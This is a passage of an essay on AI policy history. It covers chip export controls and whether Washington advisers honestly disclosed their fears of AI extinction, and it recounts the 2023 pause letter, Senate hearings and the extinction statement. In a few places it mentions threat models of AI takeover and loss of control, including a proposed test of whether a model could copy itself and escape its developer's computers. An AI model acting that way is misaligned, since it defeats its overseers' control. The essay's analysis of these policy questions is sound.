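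Defenders of the controls reply that restricting a rival's access to chips is different from racing and may reduce the pressure to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use some of that lead to work on safety. David Feith defends the controls on practical grounds in the Hudson Institute's *AI and the American Dream*, calling computing power China's main chokepoint. He cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, less than a fortieth of the 6.89 million expected on the American side.

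Other defenders see the controls as a basis for an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty on advanced chips inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concedes that China might find the treaty antagonistic but considers that charge not completely fair. Existing controls simply cut off access, it argues, while the treaty would offer a way to loosen them in return for verifiable assurances.

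Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. The lead may also be smaller than it appears from the chip figures. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling.

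The critics' boldest claim is that race rhetoric is self-fulfilling, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. Liu found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI plan, and only a cautious reference to exploring general AI in the five-year plan of March 2026. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubted that the United States and China were racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

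If these writers are right, years of American talk about a race had not yet made China join one, which weakens the case that such talk is dangerous. But the talk may have done subtler harm. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told Sacks that the new American plan, which opened by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

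The fear of a race therefore supports caution about telling officials that AI will bring decisive power. It is also a reason for researchers to ask colleagues for restraint, because one careless adviser could help start a race that would harm everyone. But it is at least as strong a reason not to promote competition with China. Danzig's 2018 warning that superiority would not protect Americans from accidents fits this fear much better. Someone who took the fear seriously could have explained loss of control to officials by emphasizing how hard AI is to control far more than the power it might bring.

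### The fear of regulating too early

When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, its listed reservations about the grant included a different worry, that heavy government involvement in AI, and especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". It feared that CSET could bring regulators in too soon by drawing attention to the security side of emerging technologies. It was reassured by its belief that CSET shared its caution and was "well-positioned to communicate carefully".

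This is a dated statement by the field's largest funder, unlike most of the testimony about the norm of caution. Open Philanthropy explained elsewhere on the page that government action could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee. For example, if AlphaZero's rapid mastery of Go had alarmed Congress into requiring licenses in 2019 for programs that learn by playing against themselves, the law would have burdened game researchers and missed the language models that alarmed people four years later, and Congress might have considered the problem solved.

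Open Philanthropy was worried about attention to AI and security in general, the kind of attention CSET existed to attract, and did not mention attention to extinction. "Communicate carefully" might have meant avoiding the subject of extinction, or not calling for laws before anyone knew what they should contain. The second reading is closer to the text, so Open Philanthropy's concern is good evidence of restraint about regulation but weak evidence of a norm against discussing extinction.

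The 80,000 Hours careers guide was similarly ambitious and restrained. When 80,000 Hours announced the original 2019 version, it published a contents list that included a section called "Be careful to avoid doing harm". In the guide, it urged people to build expertise in roles that "may one day allow them" to work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. People could prepare for later decisions in this way without having a law in mind.

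80,000 Hours made the guide's wording more direct when it revised the text in July 2023. The 2019 version began by recommending work on policy relevant to the "long-term effects" of AI, which the revision changed to "long-term effects and potentially catastrophic risks". The revision also listed a potential licensing regime among the areas worth working on, and slowing down AI development among the possible aims of policy. Both versions addressed potential recruits, not officials, so the change shows how 80,000 Hours presented its purpose and only indirectly how its readers spoke in Washington.

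The revision also reported that federal employees rarely felt responsible for remarkably good things, and more often thought they had done good by preventing policies that would have caused unintended harm. A newcomer who heard this might reasonably have decided to learn the work before proposing anything.

Fear of early regulation justified silence about extinction only if officials were likely to legislate once they heard of the danger. Before 2023, the subject had come up in the 2016 White House report and the 2022 act, neither of which restricted AI. But both texts were mild, and a more frightening campaign might have produced a stronger reaction. In 2023, when public warnings were loudest, two senators proposed licensing advanced AI.

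Even then, an adviser could have told an official that AI might one day kill everyone, that nobody yet knew which rules would help, and that the government should pay for research and hire experts in the meantime. That would have been careful communication in the 2019 grant page's sense. The official would have had to accept a grave danger without an immediate remedy, which is difficult but not absurd, since officials already do this with earthquakes.

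Luke Muehlhauser's later position shows how leaving out extinction weakens the case for regulating AI. He had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, written in a personal capacity in 2023, he said that the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI, where he considered "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" warranted, because half of the experts thought there was a reasonable chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. An official who shared his dislike of regulation but heard only about accidents and misuse might have decided to leave AI alone.

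### Having nothing to ask for

Advisers may also have said little because they had no proposal. In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that the risks and benefits of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood", and that its grant might be too early to generate useful advice.

In 2023 Muehlhauser recalled that he had once thought it difficult to identify policy goals that would clearly improve the chances of a good outcome from transformative AI. He wrote that much had changed since then and offered 12 policy ideas, which he still called tentative.

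People in AI governance argued about this history online after ChatGPT's release. One participant agreed with Muehlhauser that until recently the field had very few requests to make of government. He had not worked in governance then, and he invited others to share good collections of proposals from before 2022. He also knew of one person who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had offered nothing to use that influence for. Another commenter, who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, had objected at the time that effective altruists were seeking powerful positions without a clear idea of what to do with them. He was more comfortable with people who admitted they were gaining influence first and leaving the recommendations for later.

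Others thought the ideas had existed all along, and that researchers shared them once ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the subject more acceptable and officials suddenly asked for suggestions. One of them noted that even Muehlhauser's list contained high-level ideas, such as licensing and information security requirements, and no text that could go into a bill. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed a shortage of advocates. Its author counted at least three researchers for every advocate and described many policy ideas as "orphaned" because nobody was taking them to the people who could carry them out.

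The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a proposal. Arnold and Toner and the three groups that advised the National Security Commission on AI, among others, published ideas before 2022, but most of these ideas addressed accidents, misuse or military competition. Proposals to prevent loss of control of a superintelligent system were much rarer, and draft legislation was rarer still.

It is harder to tell whether researchers had better ideas they had not shared. Jeff Alstott was already circulating his licensing proposal in Congress by April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. He may have been drawing on years of private thought or working fast once people were interested. Dated drafts from 2019 or 2020 would help settle this, but participants in the online argument relied on their impressions.

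The shortage of proposals had causes besides silence. Marsh wrote *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, long after the subject had become respectable. He still found near-term AI policy "confusing", apart from two recommendations, and warned that some proposals look great until one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. If people who can discuss AGI openly find it this hard to choose policies, their predecessors in 2019 probably didn't have a full set of proposals that they were keeping to themselves.

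Still, silence about existential risk could prolong the shortage of proposals. Officials had little reason to ask for proposals about a danger that nobody had described to them, and without such requests, researchers had little reason to draft bills. Researchers without a draft also had little reason to raise the danger, because congressional staffers dislike hearing about a new problem from someone who expects them to find the solution.

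A funder could get stuck in the same circle even if each of its decisions is sensible. Suppose a draft bill costs $200,000 to prepare and would be worth $10 million if an official asked for it. If the chance of that is 1 percent, the draft's expected value is $100,000, so the funder declines. If officials are alarmed and the chance rises to 10 percent, the expected value is $1 million and the draft is well worth funding. But if officials become alarmed only when someone brings them a draft, the funder keeps declining and the chance stays at 1 percent.

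The release of ChatGPT, an outside event, broke this cycle. Researchers might have broken it earlier by drafting some proposals without reward, or by asking for a risk assessment, which officials can order without knowing how to prevent the danger. Senators Portman and Peters sought such an assessment in 2022 with a bill requesting expert estimates of the risk of extinction.

The lack of proposals was a better reason to avoid discussing extinction than to avoid AI policy altogether, since advisers had recommendations about accidents and misuse. It could justify leaving extinction out of a half-hour meeting with a busy staffer, but not discouraging a colleague from raising it elsewhere. An adviser had some reason to hope that a colleague would raise it, because an official who had already heard of the danger was more likely to ask what to do about it.

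## Whether leaving out extinction risk was dishonest

An adviser could have a good practical reason for not mentioning extinction and still mislead the official. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture made the harsher accusation that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. They made it in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the October 2023 post that prompted the dialogue between Habryka and Jimenez. The post was about the AI safety field as a whole, not only Washington.

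### The accusation and the replies to it

Applied to an adviser who feared extinction but talked to officials about other things, the accusation combines four claims:

1. The adviser believes that extinction or loss of control is a serious danger, and perhaps the most serious one.
2. The adviser hides this belief, as opposed to merely not getting around to it.
3. The official predictably comes away believing something false, for example that the adviser mainly worries about terrorists.
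4. Hiding a belief with that result is lying, even if every sentence was true and the adviser meant well.

Some people who replied to the post said it misstated what policy people believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent and opposes a halt to AI development isn't hiding a conviction that everyone is about to die. But an adviser who did think disaster likely would still have to answer the accusation of dishonesty.

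Others distinguished between not volunteering a view and denying it. In ordinary usage, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. A car dealer who truthfully says the first owner was careful, and doesn't mention that the second crashed the car, has not lied in this sense. But he has deceived the buyer, and few buyers would care about the difference. So Leahy and Alfour stretched the word "lying", but an adviser who avoids false statements may still be doing something wrong.

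The phrase "whatever the intention" is also too broad. A lie told for a good cause is still a lie, but people often give others false beliefs that they could have predicted but didn't want. Habryka's contractors misunderstand his work however hard he tries to explain it, and nobody would call him a liar for that. The accusation is plausible only if "hiding" means deliberately keeping the listener from finding out.

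Another reply was that Leahy and Alfour assumed a duty to disclose without defending that assumption. Silence misleads people only if they had reason to expect to be told. Someone who reads a think-tank paper on computer chips expects to learn about chips, while a senator who hires a fellow to advise on AI probably expects to hear about whatever the fellow considers the biggest danger. Leahy and Alfour would need to show that officials in general shared the senator's expectation, which is doubtful for an official who had asked for a briefing on one narrow subject.

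In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Jimenez thought the language of lying and cowardice was wrong, but agreed that people who left out their main worry were misleading others. She meant that the effects were harmful, not that the intentions were bad. She also credited the post with showing that people who hold back make it harder for everyone else to be honest. If nine advisers tell an office about terrorists and the tenth talks about extinction, the tenth sounds like a crank, even if all ten have the same fear.

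Jimenez and Habryka doubted that Conjecture met its own standard. Habryka said Conjecture had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would harm its relations with people at AI companies. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story, but she too thought Conjecture often left out information knowing this would mislead people. Even if Conjecture was hypocritical, its accusation could still be true. Jimenez was disappointed that most comments on the post complained about Conjecture's hostility and fewer discussed whether people should be more open about how worried they were.

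The dispute is easier to follow with separate words for what an adviser might do:

| Term | What the adviser does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a belief that nobody asked about | Briefs an official on chips and does not mention extinction |
| Evasion | Responds to a question without giving the view it asks for | Has a rough estimate of the danger, but replies only that the future is hard to predict |
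| Deception | Tries to give or preserve a false belief, with or without a false statement | Lets an official go on thinking that three close friends are strangers |
| Lie | States something he or she believes to be false | Says "I don't worry about extinction" while worrying about it |

An omission or an evasion is also a deception if the adviser uses it to create a false belief or keep one alive.

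### Leading with bioweapons

Suppose an adviser who fears an AI takeover more than anything else tells a Senate staffer that AI may soon help terrorists build biological weapons, and recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. The adviser believes all of this, the warning is true, and screening would help. The staffer may wrongly conclude that terrorism is the adviser's main worry, but can still judge whether screening is a good idea.

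Soares judges this case more severely. In the comments on his 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he cited as an example of cowardice a remark about terrorists and bioweapons by someone who thinks superintelligence is a pressing danger. He expected people to object that many in Washington really do care about AI-enabled biological risk, and he asked in reply what they would put first if the whole world already thought the race to superintelligence was insane. He bet that they were choosing subjects they thought would "fly".

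Advisers could usefully ask themselves that question. But failing the test shows only that they chose an argument to suit the audience, as almost everyone does when trying to persuade someone. The choice becomes deceptive when the official is relying on the adviser's ranking of dangers. If a staffer says that the senator has time for one AI bill this year and asks what it should address, an adviser who answers "DNA screening" implies that nothing matters more. If the adviser thinks screening is merely the most achievable option, they can say so.

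Soares doesn't object to working on lesser dangers. He suggests that an adviser tell a senator what they believe about extinction risk, say that the senator need not agree, and offer to cooperate in the meantime where their interests overlap. He also warns that an adviser who talks only about bioweapons this year may exasperate the same senator next year by announcing that everyone is on track to die. The senator would then have reason to wonder what else the adviser had left out.

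### Speaking calmly of "some risk"

The next case is an adviser who thinks disaster is likely but calmly tells officials that there is "some risk" of it. Jimenez called the general problem a "missing mood". She wondered whether she should instead open meetings by saying that she was deeply concerned about humanity going extinct within a decade. She would add that this would take a lot of explaining and that the scientists agreed with her. She doubted that this approach would always be right, because people who sound grave are sometimes ridiculed.

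An adviser can describe a grave risk calmly without deceiving anyone, just as a doctor can calmly deliver a terrible prognosis, provided the message is clear. But the phrase "some risk" can mislead even when it is literally true. If a teacher reports that some of the class passed when everyone did, parents will assume that some children failed. Similarly, if an adviser thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent and an official takes "some risk" to mean about 2 percent, the official underestimates the danger by a factor of 30. An adviser who chose the phrase for that reason has deceived the official, and could have avoided doing so by giving a number.

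The same phrase would be accurate from an adviser who thinks the chance is 3 percent. A reader therefore can't detect this kind of deception from a transcript without separate evidence of what the speaker believed. If most people in Washington AI policy put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 percent, as one of their acquaintances estimated, they could honestly speak of "some risk."

Soares dislikes even the word "risks" when the speaker expects disaster, because it suggests that disaster is unlikely. He wrote that a passenger in a car hurtling toward a cliff should shout "STOP" rather than propose a discussion of "gravity risks". He also complained that phrases about mitigating extreme risks let a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next.

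A mild proposal can mislead in the same way as mild wording. Discussing SB 1047, the California bill, Soares asked why anyone who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports. A legislator might reasonably infer that the danger was small or that the sponsors wanted something else. A commenter replied that the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of everything one would want. That seems a fair reason to support a modest bill, and the sponsors could explain it to legislators, who would then not assume that a modest bill meant a small danger.

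Some hesitation comes from real doubt about what to do. Another commenter, reasoning from a 25 percent chance of disaster, could not honestly say that AI development was "ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop it might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with leftists in Iran who had confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. But an adviser who doubts the remedy can still state the danger clearly, by saying that the chance of catastrophe is one in four and that nobody has a good plan.

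### A direct question in the Senate

Habryka later used an exchange from a Senate homeland security committee hearing on AI as his main example of evasion. The hearing took place on 8 March 2023, about two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. All three witnesses swore to tell "the whole truth". They were Jason Matheny of RAND, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

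Matheny's written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), was about misuse and competition with China. He warned of new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. His eight recommendations included a regulatory framework, possible tracking of the most powerful computing hardware, and safety requirements in government purchasing to keep AI systems from "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries". He did not mention AGI, extinction or loss of control. This was at most an omission, since he had said he would focus on national security and competitiveness.

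The chairman, Gary Peters, then raised the subject himself. He had co-sponsored the 2022 bill on global catastrophic risk, so he was already familiar with the idea of human extinction. According to the official transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he began his last question to the witnesses by mentioning warnings about AGI and the "apocalyptic, scary stories" people told about it. He asked what risks AGI posed, how likely it was in the near future and how fast the technology was moving.

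Givens left the likelihood to her more technical colleagues and said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. She thought AGI would raise many of today's problems in "supercharged" form. Peters said he was asking because Congress could not wait for harm to appear, as it had with earlier technologies, and needed to think a few steps ahead. Venkatasubramanian said AGI did not keep him up at night, because he expected it to cause the same harms as existing systems.

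Matheny answered last. "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question," he began. He said some measures were important whether AGI was nearer or farther away than people thought. He named regulation with outside tests or audits, control over where large amounts of computing power go, and greater awareness and capability among policymakers. Peters then closed the hearing.

Habryka said that Matheny "just responded" with "I don't know", which leaves out the second half of Matheny's answer. Habryka also said the question was about how likely and how soon "apocalyptic risks" were. Peters did use the word "apocalyptic", but when he asked how likely "that" was in the near future, he probably meant AGI itself.

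Habryka's criticism still has some force. Peters had already brought up AGI and the frightening stories about it, so Matheny would not have had to introduce a strange idea. Habryka thought the answer looked like an attempt to be "intentionally obfuscatory". The transcript also shows that Matheny talked about uncertain timing and useful policies but never addressed the part of the question about what AGI might do. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive can still have a view on whether people could control it. Venkatasubramanian had just told the committee that AGI would bring nothing new, and Matheny neither agreed nor disagreed.

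There is also good reason to take his uncertainty at face value. Expert forecasts for AGI had long ranged over decades or more, and he was under oath. Earlier in the hearing, when Senator Maggie Hassan asked about AI in cybersecurity, he had similarly said that he did not know whether defenders would keep up with attackers, though he was plainly worried about the subject and had no obvious reason to hide it. He was also willing to discuss alarming subjects. He called himself "a bit of a Debbie Downer" and talked about pathogens designed to target particular ethnic groups.

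Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, that the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defenses kept him up at night. If those were his only fears, he had nothing to hide in March. But he may have had others, and that hearing was about defense.

Matheny evaded the question if he had a more definite view and withheld it, but the public record doesn't show whether he did. The record does show that Peters received less than he asked for. A very uncertain witness can still describe that uncertainty, for example by saying that AGI might arrive in five years or in fifty and that some serious scientists fear losing control of it. That would have served Peters's stated purpose of thinking ahead better than "I do not know". Peters could also have pressed the point, and the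 committee kept the record open for another 15 days for written questions.

### Asking friends to hide an affiliation

Habryka was much less forgiving of people who asked others to hide their connections to effective altruism or to the network of people worried about existential risk. He had heard second-hand, from several effective altruists in Washington, that some of them recruited one another for important policy jobs, asked people to keep quiet about how close their friendships were, and punished those who talked openly about them. Jimenez had experienced something similar herself, though with people outside Washington who were not central to the field. A few told her that if anyone asked how they knew each other, they would play down the friendship, and they wanted her to do the same. She felt sad and frustrated because she would seem disloyal if she told the truth.

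This is worse than the other cases because the people involved were preparing a misleading answer to a direct question before anyone had asked it, and were recruiting someone else to give it. Officials can also use the information to judge how much advisers' agreement is worth. Suppose an official is undecided about a proposal, and each of three advisers is right 70 percent of the time. If the three judge the proposal independently and all support it, the odds that it is a good one are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 percent. If they are close friends who formed their opinion together and hide the friendship, the official will count three opinions when their agreement may be worth no more than one, which would make the probability only 70 percent.

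Jimenez tried to work out why hiding an affiliation with effective altruism bothered her when other kinds of privacy did not. She would not reveal that two people were dating if they wanted it kept private. She decided the difference was that dating simply feels personal, whereas people hid the affiliation because it might make it harder for them to get things done. She still had some sympathy for them. She thought journalists tended to report the movement's scandals but not its years of serious thought about AI, and that political opponents might deliberately distort the connection.

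Habryka accepted secrecy for dissidents under an authoritarian regime, and for gay people in a society that treats them unreasonably. In other cases, he thought people needed to fear that others would react quite unreasonably to the truth. Believing that the public's suspicions were false was not enough. He thought effective altruists had lost much of their claim to such secrecy when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who had sought to influence regulation in Washington, and the public now had a good reason to ask who was connected to whom. The FTX argument covers only the last weeks before 2023, but long before the collapse, officials needed to know whether their advisers were independent.

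Jimenez's provisional rule was that people could keep their distance from effective altruism and avoid bringing it up, but should answer honestly if asked and not ask others to play it down. The rule works well for someone who once attended a few meetings. It is too lenient for an adviser whose salary comes from the movement's main funder, because an official who has never heard of that funder won't know to ask.

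### What an adviser owes an official who has not asked

Even people who favor openness disagree about how much an adviser must volunteer. Jimenez leaned toward thinking it was acceptable to leave out existential risk when it was too far from the meeting's subject. A commenter who strongly agreed with Soares about how to voice concerns was not convinced that people should always voice them.

The duty to mention extinction risk is probably greater the more an official relies on the adviser's overall judgment. A researcher who testifies about chip exports owes accurate answers on that subject. But a fellow who works in a senator's office every day and is trusted to say which AI issues deserve attention would badly fail the senator by never mentioning the danger the fellow considers greatest.

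When the stakes are high, someone hired for a narrow job can have a duty to warn about dangers outside it. Suppose a homeowner hires an engineer to inspect a kitchen, and the engineer comes to suspect that the foundation may give way. The engineer should say so, even though the homeowner asked only about the kitchen, because a warning takes a minute and a collapse could kill the family. The analogy is imperfect. Engineers agree fairly well on how to test a foundation, whereas many AI experts before 2023 would have dismissed the fear of extinction. An adviser therefore also owed the official an honest account of that disagreement, but the disagreement was a poor reason to hide the fear from an official who might want to weigh both sides.

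*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, a reply to the dialogue from someone with very limited experience of such conversations in Washington, suggests that advisers state the existential stakes in terms the official can follow, explain how the proposals fit the official's own nearer-term concerns, and then listen, without feeling obliged to convince anyone. It also suggests that they tell people who is behind what. In a meeting about chips, this might take half a minute. The adviser could say who pays for the work, that he or she came to the subject out of fear that people might one day lose control of AI, that many experts think this unlikely, and that the proposal has other benefits. The official could then ask about loss of control or return to the chips.

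## How talk of extinction reached Washington in 2023, and how far practice changed

Talk of extinction became much more respectable in the eleven weeks between 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 30 May, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement naming extinction as a risk. The statement is the best-known event of that spring, but it came last, after a reporter had asked the White House press secretary about a prediction that everyone would die and a senator had read an old warning about human survival to the man who wrote it.

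### The pause letter and the White House briefing

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and released a week later, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Its signers asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

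The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction," and it also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. An official could have supported many of its proposals, such as a dedicated regulator and liability for harm, without believing in superintelligence. Even so, the institute had become much more direct since 2020, when it and two other groups listed misalignment last among the ways AI might fail inside a power grid.

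Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with limits on computing power that governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data center if necessary. Two days later he explained that he meant governments should destroy such a data center even at some risk of nuclear retaliation, not that they should use nuclear weapons themselves.

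He also wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe and were more willing to admit it in private than in public. If he was right, the caution extended well beyond Washington.

The article reached the White House within a day. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, its reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. The White House transcript of 30 March shows that the room laughed when Doocy asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She replied that there was a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in answering his questions about AI. She also referred him to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she described as covering safety, civil rights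 and civil liberties, and thanked him "for the drama" before moving on.

People who had advised caution could have cited this exchange as an example of what they feared, but Doocy asked the question partly to get laughs, and some of the laughter was at him. Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking the subject "very seriously". She was a spokeswoman with nothing to announce, and her answers don't show what officials working on AI thought.

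Effective altruists argued about the article as it spread. In the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter expected that the proposal would fail, that "we lose credibility", and that it would become harder to work with people who were sympathetic to safety but wanted to use AI. Another strongly opposed sharing the article outside effective altruist and rationalist circles, especially with people who knew little about the risks. The comment is a rare written example of someone urging others to keep the extinction argument away from outsiders. Other readers voted it down, and one replied that *TIME* had a print readership of 1.6 million.

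A third commenter tested the fear by sending the article to four friends who did not work on AI and were not effective altruists. One had trouble seeing why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the danger intuitive and the article overwrought, but also favored precautions. The commenter acknowledged that four friends are a poor guide to public opinion.

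The discussion also addressed the fear that one bad article could discredit everyone who worried about AI in public, which can happen when only a few people do. By the end of March, those people included Elon Musk and several well-known scientists, and a commenter argued that readers were becoming less likely to lump them all together. If so, the credibility argument for caution was stronger in 2018 than in the spring of 2023.

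### Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse it. He told *The New York Times* that he found it hard to see how to keep "bad actors" from doing harm with AI. His longer-term worries included the end of humanity, according to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). Neowin also quoted him as saying he left so that he "could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google".

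Geoffrey Hinton may have been holding back before he quit Google, but he had also changed his mind about how soon AI could become smarter than people. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes an interview in which he said he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and "obviously, I no longer think that". Some of the people who began speaking in 2023 were therefore not revealing an old fear, and their earlier silence is not evidence of a norm against talking about extinction.

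On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening remarks that his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He later quoted a line Altman wrote in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was.

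Altman said he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He did not correct Blumenthal's interpretation of his warning. Marcus noticed and, after answering the question about jobs himself, told the committee that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that it was "germane to find out" what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

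This exchange is clearer than Jason Matheny's in March because Altman had already published his view. Senator Blumenthal read it to him, misinterpreted it, and asked him about it directly. Altman's first answer, which was at least an evasion, did not correct the mistake. His second was so general that it could have covered anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Altman may have thought that a hearing about chatbots was the wrong place for the subject, but Blumenthal had already raised it.

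Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us", and to name the reforms they would want. Altman proposed a licensing agency and safety tests. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. This would test for loss of control, but Altman presented it as a technical standard and did not tell the senators how its result might matter to human survival.

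### The statement of 30 May

Two weeks later, Altman was much more direct. He signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia signed too.

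The statement proposed no policy and did not explain how AI might cause extinction. Its signatories included Yudkowsky, who favored a halt to AI development, and Altman, who was racing to build AGI. The lack of detail helps explain why so many people signed it. But a staffer who read it would learn only that eminent people thought AI might kill everyone, not whether they feared terrorists using AI or a system that nobody could stop.

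The organizers seem to have been trying to end a silence about the most severe risks. Their preamble acknowledged that it could be "difficult to voice concerns" about these risks, and they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns, so that everyone would know that everyone else knew it too, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on LessWrong, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. The word "further" implies that the subject had already become more acceptable to discuss.

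Senators responded quickly, as the choice of witnesses at the next hearing shows. On 25 July, according to Hendrix, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Russell, Bengio and Amodei, who had all signed the statement. The witness list is better evidence of a change than Blumenthal's own remarks. He said that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, but he had said almost the same in May, when he was mainly worried about jobs and deepfakes.

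### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

The congressional staffers Orpheus met in May and June 2023 were hearing about extinction at the time. Orpheus had started at the Center for AI Safety in March and was helping it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. The trip was Orpheus's idea, and the center approved it. It was meant to raise awareness of AI risk, find out how offices thought about it and what their priorities were, and get reactions to the center's proposals, which included a licensing system.

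Most of the AI governance people Orpheus consulted beforehand thought the work was important and neglected but were unsure about it. Several were in favor, especially if Orpheus used particular tactics. One "fairly prominent" person explicitly did not want Orpheus to go. Orpheus and hath's account of this is more direct than most testimony about requests to stay quiet, because Orpheus received the request. But the person objected to a newcomer lobbying Congress, which may have had as much to do with Orpheus's inexperience as with extinction.

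Orpheus sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, and many replied. Most who agreed to meet were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who are fairly junior. Orpheus usually began by describing the center and its work on "global security risks from advanced AI", then paused for questions. After the extinction statement came out, Orpheus mentioned that too. Staffers often asked about extinction, and they also asked how to handle deepfakes and how to regulate without losing to China.

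Many of them said they could see how AI might threaten global security, though Orpheus had expected some to laugh. Some were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Few had strong opinions. They were grateful to meet someone who would explain what a large language model was.

Their interest seldom led to action. Many seemed sincerely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was. In 6 to 8 percent of the meetings, Orpheus counted staffers who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to help with legislation, about four in all. Two members of Congress agreed to an introduction.

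Orpheus warned that such meetings are hard to judge, because staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. The sample was also favorable, since staffers who answer an email about AI are more curious about it than those who delete it, and AI was in the news every week. The meetings are decent evidence that an adviser could mention extinction in a congressional office by May 2023 without an obvious disaster, but they don't show that an adviser could have done so in 2019.

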